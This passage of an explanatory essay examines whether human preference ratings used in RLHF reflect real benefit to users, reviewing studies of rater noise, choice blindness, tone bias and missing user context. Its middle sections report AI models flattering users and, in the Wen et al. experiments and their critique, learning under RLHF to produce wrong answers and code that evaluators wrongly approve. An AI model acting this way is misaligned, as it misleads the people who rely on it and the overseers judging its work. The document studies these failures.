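Ghafouri and colleagues next examined what would happen if developers relied only on the more consistent people in PluriHarms. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied in general. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.2 points. The abstract describes this gap as a shift in mean ratings, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

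The paper also states that filtering changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation, described in an appendix, that repeatedly drew five people and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to combine these two results. A developer who kept only the consistent raters would see changes on about 11% of prompts, in a dataset that Li and colleagues had filled with borderline cases.

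It is also doubtful that the measure identifies unreliable people. PluriHarms contains mild and severe requests on the same theme, so a careful participant who rates them very differently will look less consistent than one who rates them all as dangerous. This could explain part of the finding that "inconsistent" people were more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering on this basis would produce better reward models. A developer also couldn't easily screen such people out in advance, because age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the variation.

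All of these data are scores, but RLHF usually relies on choices between two responses, and scores can drift without changing a choice. If a rater would give 80 to one response and 40 to the other, neither a 15-point drop in one score nor a bad mood that lowers both would change the order. With scores of 62 and 58, the same 15-point drop could reverse it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete texts is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question. The PluriHarms results are especially remote from the café case because participants rated how harmful a request was and never saw a reply. Overall, these data give good reason to distrust close calls about contested subjects, but they don't show how many pairwise choices would change.

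### Choices that depend on the setting

If raters form their preferences while answering, how developers ask should affect the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this with trajectories, which are sequences of actions in a task. The interface design and the training people received changed which trajectories they said they preferred, even though the underlying reward stayed the same. The paper suggests treating RLHF judgments as survey measurements, which depend partly on how the survey is designed.

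We know less about comparisons between chatbot responses. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls the design of these interfaces "more of an art than a science", because researchers have not studied the effects of subtle changes well. An older result suggests the effects are sometimes small. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) compared people who had answered a language model's questions about their preferences with people who had described their preferences in their own words. The two groups later gave similar answers to test questions. The comparison used the proportion of each group that answered "yes", so it could have missed individual changes that cancelled out.

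In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

Wu concludes that the setting in which developers collect preferences shapes those preferences, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen and didn't ask them to choose again, so we can't tell whether they would have chosen differently. In 34.5% of the swaps, the written explanation fitted the response that the participant had originally picked, which suggests that participants kept some memory of their real choice. In another 21%, the explanation fitted the response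 swapped in. One participant chose a response that connected the name "morning star" with Venus, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which said that Lucifer is a planet.

Wu's result therefore casts more doubt on raters' explanations than on their choices. Asking the café rater to justify picking response A may not verify premise 1, because the rater could probably have argued just as fluently for response B.

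### What averaging can repair

A developer could argue that individual choices are unreliable but the noise averages out, which is correct when the noise comes from guessing. Suppose that half of the raters have no real preference and guess, while the other half pick the better response 90% of the time. A rater drawn at random is then right 70% of the time, so a majority of 11 is right about 92% of the time, as in the earlier calculation.

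Averaging fails when raters tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the better response puts its most important point in the last sentence. Half of the raters read to the end and are right 70% of the time, while the others stop early and are right only 10% of the time. A rater drawn at random is then right 40% of the time, and by the formula from Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of 11 such raters is right only about 25% of the time.

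| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 50% (everyone guesses) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% (shared bias) | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Many comparisons have only one rater, so the reward model averages across similar pairs. Guessing shrinks the gaps between its scores but doesn't change their order. If raters who pay attention split 90 to 10, the Bradley–Terry gap is about 2.2. When half of all raters guess, the split becomes 70 to 30 and the gap falls to 0.85, but the better response still scores higher. If everyone guesses, as they might about replies to "Hello", the expected gap is zero, which is sensible for two equally good greetings.

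Wu reversed some of the recorded choices in Anthropic's data before training reward models on them. In the smaller of two models, reversing a random 10% of choices reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% by 4.5 points. The average gap between scores shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of choices were wrong in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger one.

Errors on close pairs did far more damage. Reversing the 30% of choices with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Reversing all of the close choices introduces more error than guessing would, because a rater who guesses is wrong only half of the time. It resembles a bias that pushes every rater toward the wrong choice whenever two responses are hard to tell apart.

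Ghafouri and colleagues agree that some variation in raters' choices is usable. If a rater would choose response A in 75% of contexts, they think it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But they object that the usual noise models can't distinguish a rater who is torn between two good considerations from one who has no preference or is reacting to the wording. They also argue that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction, although their evidence relies on the doubtful measure of consistency described above.

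They concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The retest is consistent with this, since people repeated their "much better" choices more often. If response A had answered a question about opening a bookshop instead, we could reasonably trust one quick choice against it. But this is less help when both answers are competent, and most raters now compare competent answers.

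Developers can give strong preferences more weight, but they need a way to measure strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) finds that raters' own statements of how strong their preferences are help train a reward model, though less than the level of agreement among raters does. Developers can also ask raters to judge some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, and estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would expose a rater who guesses, but not one who always stops reading before the sentence about rent, because that rater would make the same mistake both times.

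## Whether raters reward what helps or what looks helpful

A rater may consistently prefer a response because of its tone. Premise 2 holds only if the response the rater thinks is better would actually do more for the task as the rater understands it. Checking a budget takes longer than noticing that an answer sounds confident, so raters have some reason to rely on features that are quick to spot and that good answers often share. To find out how much raters do this, researchers have compared their judgments with a more reliable standard, such as a careful fact-check or an answer key.

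### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to check summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models, for ten kinds of error. Other crowdworkers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less, either because the scorers cared less about accuracy or didn't notice the mistakes.

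To see whether tone hides mistakes, the researchers told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without telling the crowdworkers. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and compared with texts in the models' ordinary style, this shortfall was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than the ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

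These crowdworkers were answering a question about facts, and tone doesn't affect whether a statement is true. A rater might reasonably prefer a confident answer because it is easier to follow, but that has no bearing on its accuracy. The result is limited because the cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, so some were probably more accurate but less useful. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were also strongly correlated (0.68), though Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may sound more assertive.

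Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and that it influences their answers to specific questions. If so, a café rater who likes response A may also mark its figures as correct.

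### Agreement with the user

Response A also tells the café user what they hope to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

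To see whether raters' choices could have encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's early helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning with the others held constant. No single feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also tended to favour truthful responses.

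Another experiment used 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a response that agreed convincingly with a user's false belief and one that corrected the belief and explained why it was wrong. Five people judged each pair, without access to the internet or other ways of checking facts. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human comparisons, scored the response that agreed with the user higher in 45% of the hardest cases.

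These crowdworkers were not the people who held the false beliefs, so personal flattery can't explain their mistakes. They probably couldn't tell which response was true. Sharma and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by generating 4,096 candidates for each agreeable response and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. We can therefore learn from the experiment what can happen when a false answer is very persuasive, but much less about how often raters meet one.

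Later work has narrowed the finding. Raters who prefer agreement don't necessarily prefer sycophancy, because an assistant that agrees with a correct claim is being accurate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader assess both how far each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. The grader agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

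These researchers, most of them at Meta, examined three datasets. HH-RLHF is the published collection of Anthropic's early comparisons. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people submit prompts and vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

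| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference appears where agreeing is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter people.

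The exception is large, though. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, presumably something like a poor excuse for treating a friend badly. Their preference for agreement grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, whereas the preference among HH-RLHF raters fell from 12.5 to 2.9. We therefore can't assume that raters become more demanding when a mistake would have serious consequences, as it would for the café user.

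Neither study isolates the effect of undeserved agreement. Sharma's team held other features constant but did not separate valid claims from invalid ones. Bhattacharjee's team separated them but reported figures that don't control for other features, so an agreeable response may have won because it was clearer. Even if raters judge well when they reward agreement, because most users in a dataset are right, a model trained on their choices may learn to agree with everyone.

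### Features that predict raters' choices

In the studies of assertiveness and sycophancy, researchers decided in advance what to look for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead discovered the relevant features from the data. They represented each response as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the text's meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each of these differences from a few reusable parts. The network had 32 of these parts, or features, and about four were active for any one pair.

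To find out what each feature meant, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs where the feature was strong and asked how the responses differed. A smaller model then tested the description on other pairs, and the researchers dropped descriptions that didn't fit. They estimated how much each remaining feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 at predicting raters' choices, and a reward model scored 0.766. The features therefore capture much of what drives those choices, but far from all of it.

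Some features concern presentation. On LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered that chance by 14 points. Response A has two qualities that Community Alignment raters favoured: it gives concrete steps rather than advice about mindset (17 points), and it is optimistic and leaves out criticism (12 points).

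Some of these preferences may be justified. Headings can make a long answer easier to use, and a clear plan is often more helpful than general encouragement. The estimates are also correlations. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, where raters may choose mainly by correctness, so we can learn little from the results about whether raters would notice arithmetic errors.

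Raters in different datasets also want opposite things. HH-RLHF raters favoured deflecting unethical requests, and engaging with violent or illegal ones lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. LMArena voters most strongly disfavoured refusals, which lowered the chance of winning by 31 points. The researchers read examples and found that the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests and that voters had chosen an unsafe alternative. Reddit users, whose votes made up another dataset, favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment raters disfavoured such answers. Response B might therefore do better with Reddit voters than with Community Alignment raters.

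These conflicts show that a feature's popularity in one dataset is poor evidence that it helps users elsewhere. A joke that suits a forum, for example, may spoil a serious consultation. The conflicts don't prove that either group is wrong, because the groups answered different questions in different settings. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may train a model on contradictory preferences without noticing.

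Sound judgments by raters can also produce errors in a reward model. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva's team looked at examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the requests, so raters had good reason to reject these answers. They probably didn't dislike the topic itself, since 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise sustainability when a user asks about it.

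Training on raters' choices can also make a reward model less superficial. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open-source reward model with a later version whose training included HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, other features being equal. Harmless texts went from scoring 0.85 points below harmful ones to 2.09 above. The later version still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs, but some of those human choices may have been mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on only 34% of the pairs where both versions had disagreed with them, although language models may make the same mistakes as each other.

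### When approval rises and correctness does not

An occasional misjudgment matters more if training teaches the assistant to cause it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this on two tasks with answer keys. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators from Upwork had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it. The researchers compared the verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF.

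RLHF raised approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming, but correctness barely improved. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that evaluators approved, for questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
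| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests standing in for raters | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before, but the answers they were judging had changed. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The reading model's invented evidence was now more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first.

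In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model never received the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its score by sounding persuasive.

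Chandna and colleagues reran the set-up that used Chatbot Arena votes, with a newer language model and full passages for both the answering model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but withheld the missing information again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not test the other two set-ups or repeat the human evaluations.

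*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check a long article. This is a fair defence of giving the reward model limited information, but a less convincing one of hiding the passage from the model that had to answer, since a user who asks about a document normally lets the assistant read it.

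The critique therefore removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF made the reading model more misleading. But evaluators who had the text in front of them and a bonus for being right still approved about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The critique also weakens the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off during training, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect there. They do not doubt the general danger, and they note that models trained on users' own feedback have misled people in real products.

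### What selection does to the error

Developers train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, so we need to know what happens to benefit when they select for a score that partly reflects appearance. Suppose that the score of a response is the sum of two parts:

$$S = B + A$$

Here $B$ is how much the response would help, and $A$ is everything else that affects the score, such as warmth or layout. For simplicity, we assume that $A$ and $B$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the score is then $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

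Now suppose the assistant writes 16 drafts and shows the user the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft's score is about 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50, above average. Because benefit and appearance vary equally, each contributes half of this, rising by about 1.25 standard deviations.

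A developer who read the rise in score as a rise in benefit would overestimate the improvement by a factor of two. Independent error reduces the benefit of selection but does not reverse it, so the user is still much better off than with a random draft. Selecting directly for benefit would have raised benefit by 1.77, so selecting by the flawed score achieves about 71% of the possible gain.

For benefit to fall, the drafts that look better must tend to help less. Write $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_A$ for the standard deviations of benefit and appearance, and $\rho$ for the correlation between them. When variables are normal, each extra point of score predicts a fixed change in benefit, equal to the covariance of benefit and score divided by the variance of the score:

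$$\frac{\text{Cov}(B, S)}{\text{Var}(S)} = \frac{\sigma_B^2 + \rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_A^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Picking the highest-scoring draft always raises the expected score, so expected benefit falls exactly when this fraction is negative. The denominator is a variance and can't be negative. The numerator is negative when $\sigma_B + \rho\,\sigma_A < 0$, which means

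$$\rho < -\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}$$

A correlation can't be lower than −1, so this is possible only if appearance varies more than benefit does. If they vary equally, even a strong negative correlation between them leaves some gain in benefit.

In the café case, suppose that appearance varies twice as much as benefit, because drafts range from gushing to blunt and raters react strongly to the difference. Benefit then falls if the correlation between appearance and benefit is below −0.5. The table shows the average change in benefit, in standard deviations, when the assistant picks the highest-scoring of 16 drafts. The last column gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two random drafts also benefits the user more.

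| Correlation between benefit and appearance | Rise in score | Change in benefit | Higher-scoring draft is more beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | +0.79 | 65% |
| −0.3 | 3.4 | +0.36 | 57% |
| −0.5 | 3.1 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.7 | 2.6 | −0.48 | 41% |

The score rises substantially in every row, so a developer who watched only the score could not tell whether users were gaining or losing. The last column is easier to test. In this model, benefit falls only when choosing by score does worse than choosing at random, and a developer could check for that by comparing a sample of pairs with reliable evidence of what helps.

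The correlation between benefit and appearance depends on the request. Menu corrections are just as useful in a friendly tone, so for proofreading the two may be roughly independent. For the business plan, drafts that mention the rent will usually sound less encouraging, which makes the correlation negative. It need not be close to −1, because a good draft can give the warning kindly and suggest a cheaper way to start. The figures in the table are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real ones for each kind of request.

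The same condition applies to RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the variables are normal, the ideal solution given earlier changes average benefit by $(\sigma_B^2 + \rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B)/\beta$. A weaker penalty makes this change larger but doesn't alter its sign. Real responses may not fit these assumptions. Early in training, an assistant can raise its score by answering the question and fixing obvious mistakes, which also helps users. Once its answers are competent, flattery may be one of the few easy ways left to raise the score, so the correlation $\rho$ could fall as training continues.

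The calculation also helps explain the dispute about the reading experiment. A score that contains no information about correctness can rise while correctness stays the same, as in the third row of the table. A reward model that is never given the passage is close to this case. When Chandna's team supplied the passage, the score could reward correct answers, and accuracy improved.

The sycophancy experiments show dilution and, more worryingly, an increase in some kinds of sycophancy during training. When Sharma's team used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. In a harder test, they started with a model they had told to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 responses about the most difficult misconceptions. About 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect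 judge chose. Selecting with the reward model helped, but much less than it could have. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, two kinds of sycophancy increased. Users may still have benefited overall, since sycophancy is only one part of how good an answer is.

### Experts, tools and answer keys

Developers could hire better raters. Hosking's team think that trained and well-motivated raters would at least partly reduce the problem. The evaluators in the reading experiment were already better qualified than typical crowdworkers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so greater expertise might have helped more than these results suggest.

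Time may matter as much as skill. The answer key for the reading task came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, so careful readers could evidently find the answers. An accountant with an hour to spare would almost certainly notice that the café plan omits rent. But OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,000 prompts, which would take one full-time accountant about sixteen years at an hour each. Developers can pay for that much time on a small set of important cases, and must then hope the reward model generalises from them.

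Tools can make checking quicker. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions had no internet access, and a search would presumably have settled many of their doubts. In the programming experiment, evaluators could write tests and run the code, but some wrong programs from the trained model still passed every test an evaluator wrote, usually three to five. Training had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, so the model may have learned to pass the kind of test that people find easy to write.

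A tool also finds only the problems its user thinks to look for. A spreadsheet will add up the café's costs correctly and still give the wrong total if nobody enters the rent. What happened in month five would expose the omission, but raters could use that evidence only if they judged after the outcome or a simulation of it.

For some tasks, developers can score answers against an answer key instead of relying on a rater's impression. When Wen's team trained models on true correctness, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The programming benchmark has about 34 tests per problem, which are much harder to pass by luck than two simple ones. But a program can pass them all and still be too tangled for the user to maintain. Someone still has to judge whether the code is readable, and that person can be misled by appearances in the same way.

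The café question is only partly checkable. A developer could verify that the money runs out in month five and reject any response that gets this wrong, which would catch response A's most serious failure. But the developer couldn't verify whether this user should accept a smaller income for a few years in return for running their own business, and a rater who has checked every figure might still weigh that trade-off differently from the user.

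## Whether a rater can judge on the user's behalf

Suppose a careful rater spends an hour on the café plan, notices the missing rent and picks response B. But the user owns the building and has no rent to pay, so response B's warning is mistaken and response A, with its list of next steps, is more useful. The rater who enjoyed the praise and picked response A in ninety seconds made the better choice by luck.

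Premise 3 requires the rater's judgment to fit this particular user. The careful rater's choice does not fit because nobody supplied one relevant fact.

### Three questions behind one click

A rater who clicks on a response could be answering any of the questions below, and one rater could answer them differently.

| Question | A possible answer in the café case | What would show that the answer is wrong |
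|---|---|---|
| Which response would I like to receive? | A, because the rater enjoys encouragement | The rater changes their mind on a second reading |
| Which response would this user like? | A, because the user sounds excited | The user reads both and prefers B |
| Which response would do this user more good? | B, because the money runs out in month five | The user pays no rent |

Instructions can steer raters towards one of these questions, but the effect depends on who the rater is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants selected the answer they would prefer to receive. The questions were their own, so their preferences were also the user's. A paid rater who followed the same instruction for a stranger's question would report only their own taste. OpenAI told raters to infer what the prompt's writer wanted, which is closer to predicting what the user would like.

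Premise 3 is about predicting the user's approval. A rater who could tell directly what would benefit the user wouldn't need to predict it. The developer could then replace premises 3 and 4 with the single claim that the rater knows what benefits the user, which is why using experts as raters is attractive.

### What the rater doesn't know

The café rater sees one message and a business plan. They don't know the user's aims, such as whether the café has to support a family or just keep someone busy in retirement. They don't know how much the user already knows, and someone who has run restaurants for twenty years may need no explanation of cash flow. They know little about the user's circumstances, such as who owns the building. They also can't know how the user will feel after a year of starting work at five in the morning, which the user doesn't know yet either.

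These gaps limit how accurate any rater can be. Suppose that many users send the same café prompt, that a share $w$ of them pay rent and would benefit more from response B, and that the rest own their premises and would benefit more from A. A rater who sees only the prompt has to make the same choice for everyone, so the choice is right for at most a share

$$\max(w,\ 1-w)$$

of users. If 90% pay rent, the ceiling is 90%, and if 60% do, it is 60%. Adding raters or giving them more time won't raise it. For many requests the ceiling is close to 100%, because nearly everyone who asks an assistant to correct their spelling wants the same thing.

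When some mistakes do more harm than others, the response that suits most users may not be the one that does the most good overall. Suppose that 20 of 100 users rent their homes and the other 80 own theirs. Each renter who receives A rather than B loses 100 units of benefit, because they lose their savings. Each owner who receives B rather than A loses 5 units, because they waste time on a warning that doesn't apply to them. Giving everyone A loses 2,000 units in total, and giving everyone B loses 400. A rater who wants to do the most good should therefore choose B, but one who is predicting what most users would approve of should choose A.

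A third response that asked whether the user pays rent might be better than both, but raters can choose only between the responses they see.

### Disagreements about who is asking

When a prompt doesn't specify the user's purpose or expertise, raters make different assumptions about them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

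The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. The prompt had more than one reasonable interpretation in 20% of those from MultiPref and 22% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, someone told a model to pretend to be a database server. One response was an introduction from the server, and the other was a command prompt.

In 10% of the disagreements in each dataset, the responses suited users with different levels of expertise. For example, one user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. One answer used the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which might help a physics student but confuse almost anyone else. Length was a more common cause of disagreement (38% and 44%), and some of those disagreements may also reflect guesses about the user, since a beginner often needs more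 explanation.

Reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when the researchers trained them on each rater's choice. In principle, a split vote should produce a smaller gap between the two responses' scores, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry examples. But the model has to predict from the text which pairs will divide people, and it presumably often can't. An assistant trained on its scores would learn to give physics students and beginners the same explanation.

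Zhang and colleagues also found that AI judges, language models that compare responses in place of people, unfairly marked down some systems for asking the user to clarify an unclear prompt. If human raters do the same, training on their choices would discourage an assistant from asking the café user about rent.

### Outsiders compared with the people concerned

We can test how well outsiders understand someone by comparing their judgments with that person's own. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 US social media users to submit posts they had written and mark which emotions each expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six outsiders then labelled each of the 729 posts. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

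Outsiders often misidentified writers' emotions, and being demographically similar to the writer helped only a little. Averaged across the emotions, similar outsiders detected 29% of the emotions that writers had reported, and the others detected 24%. Fewer than 40% of the emotions that each group named matched the writer's own labels. Five language models did better than either group, detecting 50%. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

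An outsider who chose "excitement" when the writer had chosen "joy" was marked wrong, which made the task harder. The writers' labels may also contain mistakes, since some people marked plainly emotional posts as neutral. Outsiders did very well when a post contained an explicit cue such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts like one introducing a pet dove called Toki, which the writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. A rater may likewise understand a user who writes "please be blunt" but misread one who only attaches a business plan.

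Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, tested something closer to premise 3. Crowdworkers held conversations of about ten turns each with an AI, then rated how much they liked the conversations. For 96 of these conversations, three outsiders read the transcript and rated it as if they were the user.

In conversations about a personal experience, the outsiders' average rating was almost unrelated to the user's (a correlation of 0.14, which could easily be due to chance). In conversations about a factual topic, such as the history of the piano, the correlation was 0.35. One user who had talked about moving out west gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67.

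The outsiders also agreed poorly with one another, so part of the problem is noise in their ratings rather than a shared misunderstanding of the user. In the factual conversations, their ratings of the AI's consistency predicted the user's liking slightly better (0.47) than their guesses about liking did. There were only 46 conversations, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, developers might learn more about what users like by asking raters about something visible in the text than by asking them to imagine being the user.

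The writers reported how they felt, and the crowdworkers reported how much they enjoyed a conversation. Neither study measured benefit, since a person can enjoy a conversation that does them no good. These results weaken the claim that raters can predict what users will approve of, but they don't show whether raters can tell what would help users.

### Telling the rater about the user

If missing information is the problem, developers could supply it. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) added background to vague prompts by inventing follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the background might include that the user has hypertension. They drew 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test language models, and three AI models all judged that 1,881 of them needed more context.

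People on Prolific then compared responses from three pairs of models, with three raters for each comparison. Without background, an average of 66–71% of raters sided with the majority, depending on the pair of models. With background, the average was 71–75%, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Raters who saw the background also had to complete a checklist comparing each response against it before choosing, which may account for some of the increase.

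When only the raters saw the background, the model they preferred overall did not change in any of the three pairs. When the models had also seen it before responding, the preferred model changed in two of the three. This makes sense if neither original response mentioned blood pressure, since a rater who learns about the user's hypertension can't reward advice that neither response gives. Even where the overall preference stayed the same, individual choices may have changed and cancelled out in the totals.

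A user's background matters more when the user is unusually vulnerable. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models for advice on health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients, and an AI judge scored the safety of each response from 1 to 7, with and without seeing the client's profile. For highly vulnerable clients, such as a gig worker with two children, credit card debt and no savings, the average score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the profile.

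The size of this fall is uncertain because the judge's instructions allowed it to take off a point for highly vulnerable users, and the researchers didn't check its scores against human experts. Each score also covers only one response, so a fall in scores may not change which response in a pair is better. If both become less safe by the same amount, the better one stays the same.

Users could try to solve the problem themselves by saying more in their prompts. When Kempermann and colleagues added five facts about the client to the question, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point lower than the score the judge gave without seeing the client's profile. Users seem to know what matters, since the kinds of fact that ordinary users said they would mention were largely the ones professionals considered most relevant, but five facts leave out a lot of relevant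 information.

The result of a comparison can also reverse when the rater judges for a different user. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare answers to programming problems on behalf of different imaginary users. The judges preferred GPT-5.1's answer to that of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, in 3% of comparisons when judging for a beginner and in 91% when judging for an advanced developer. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 often gave a short solution, while the smaller model explained its answer like a tutor.

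The researchers partly built this reversal into the experiment by writing the users' preferences into their descriptions. It still illustrates how much a rater's choice can depend on whom they imagine. When the researchers rewrote the problems to reflect the beginner's needs, GPT-5.1's share of wins for that user rose from 3% to 77%, so the model could apparently write for a beginner when the prompt made those needs clear.

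A judge given background information may not use it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges and found that they rarely changed a verdict when new context conflicted with their assumptions. The judge in *Safe for Whom?* did change its scores, perhaps because it already associated debt and illness with danger. A human rater who assumes that every café pays rent might also overlook a line about owning the building.

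### When an outsider judges better

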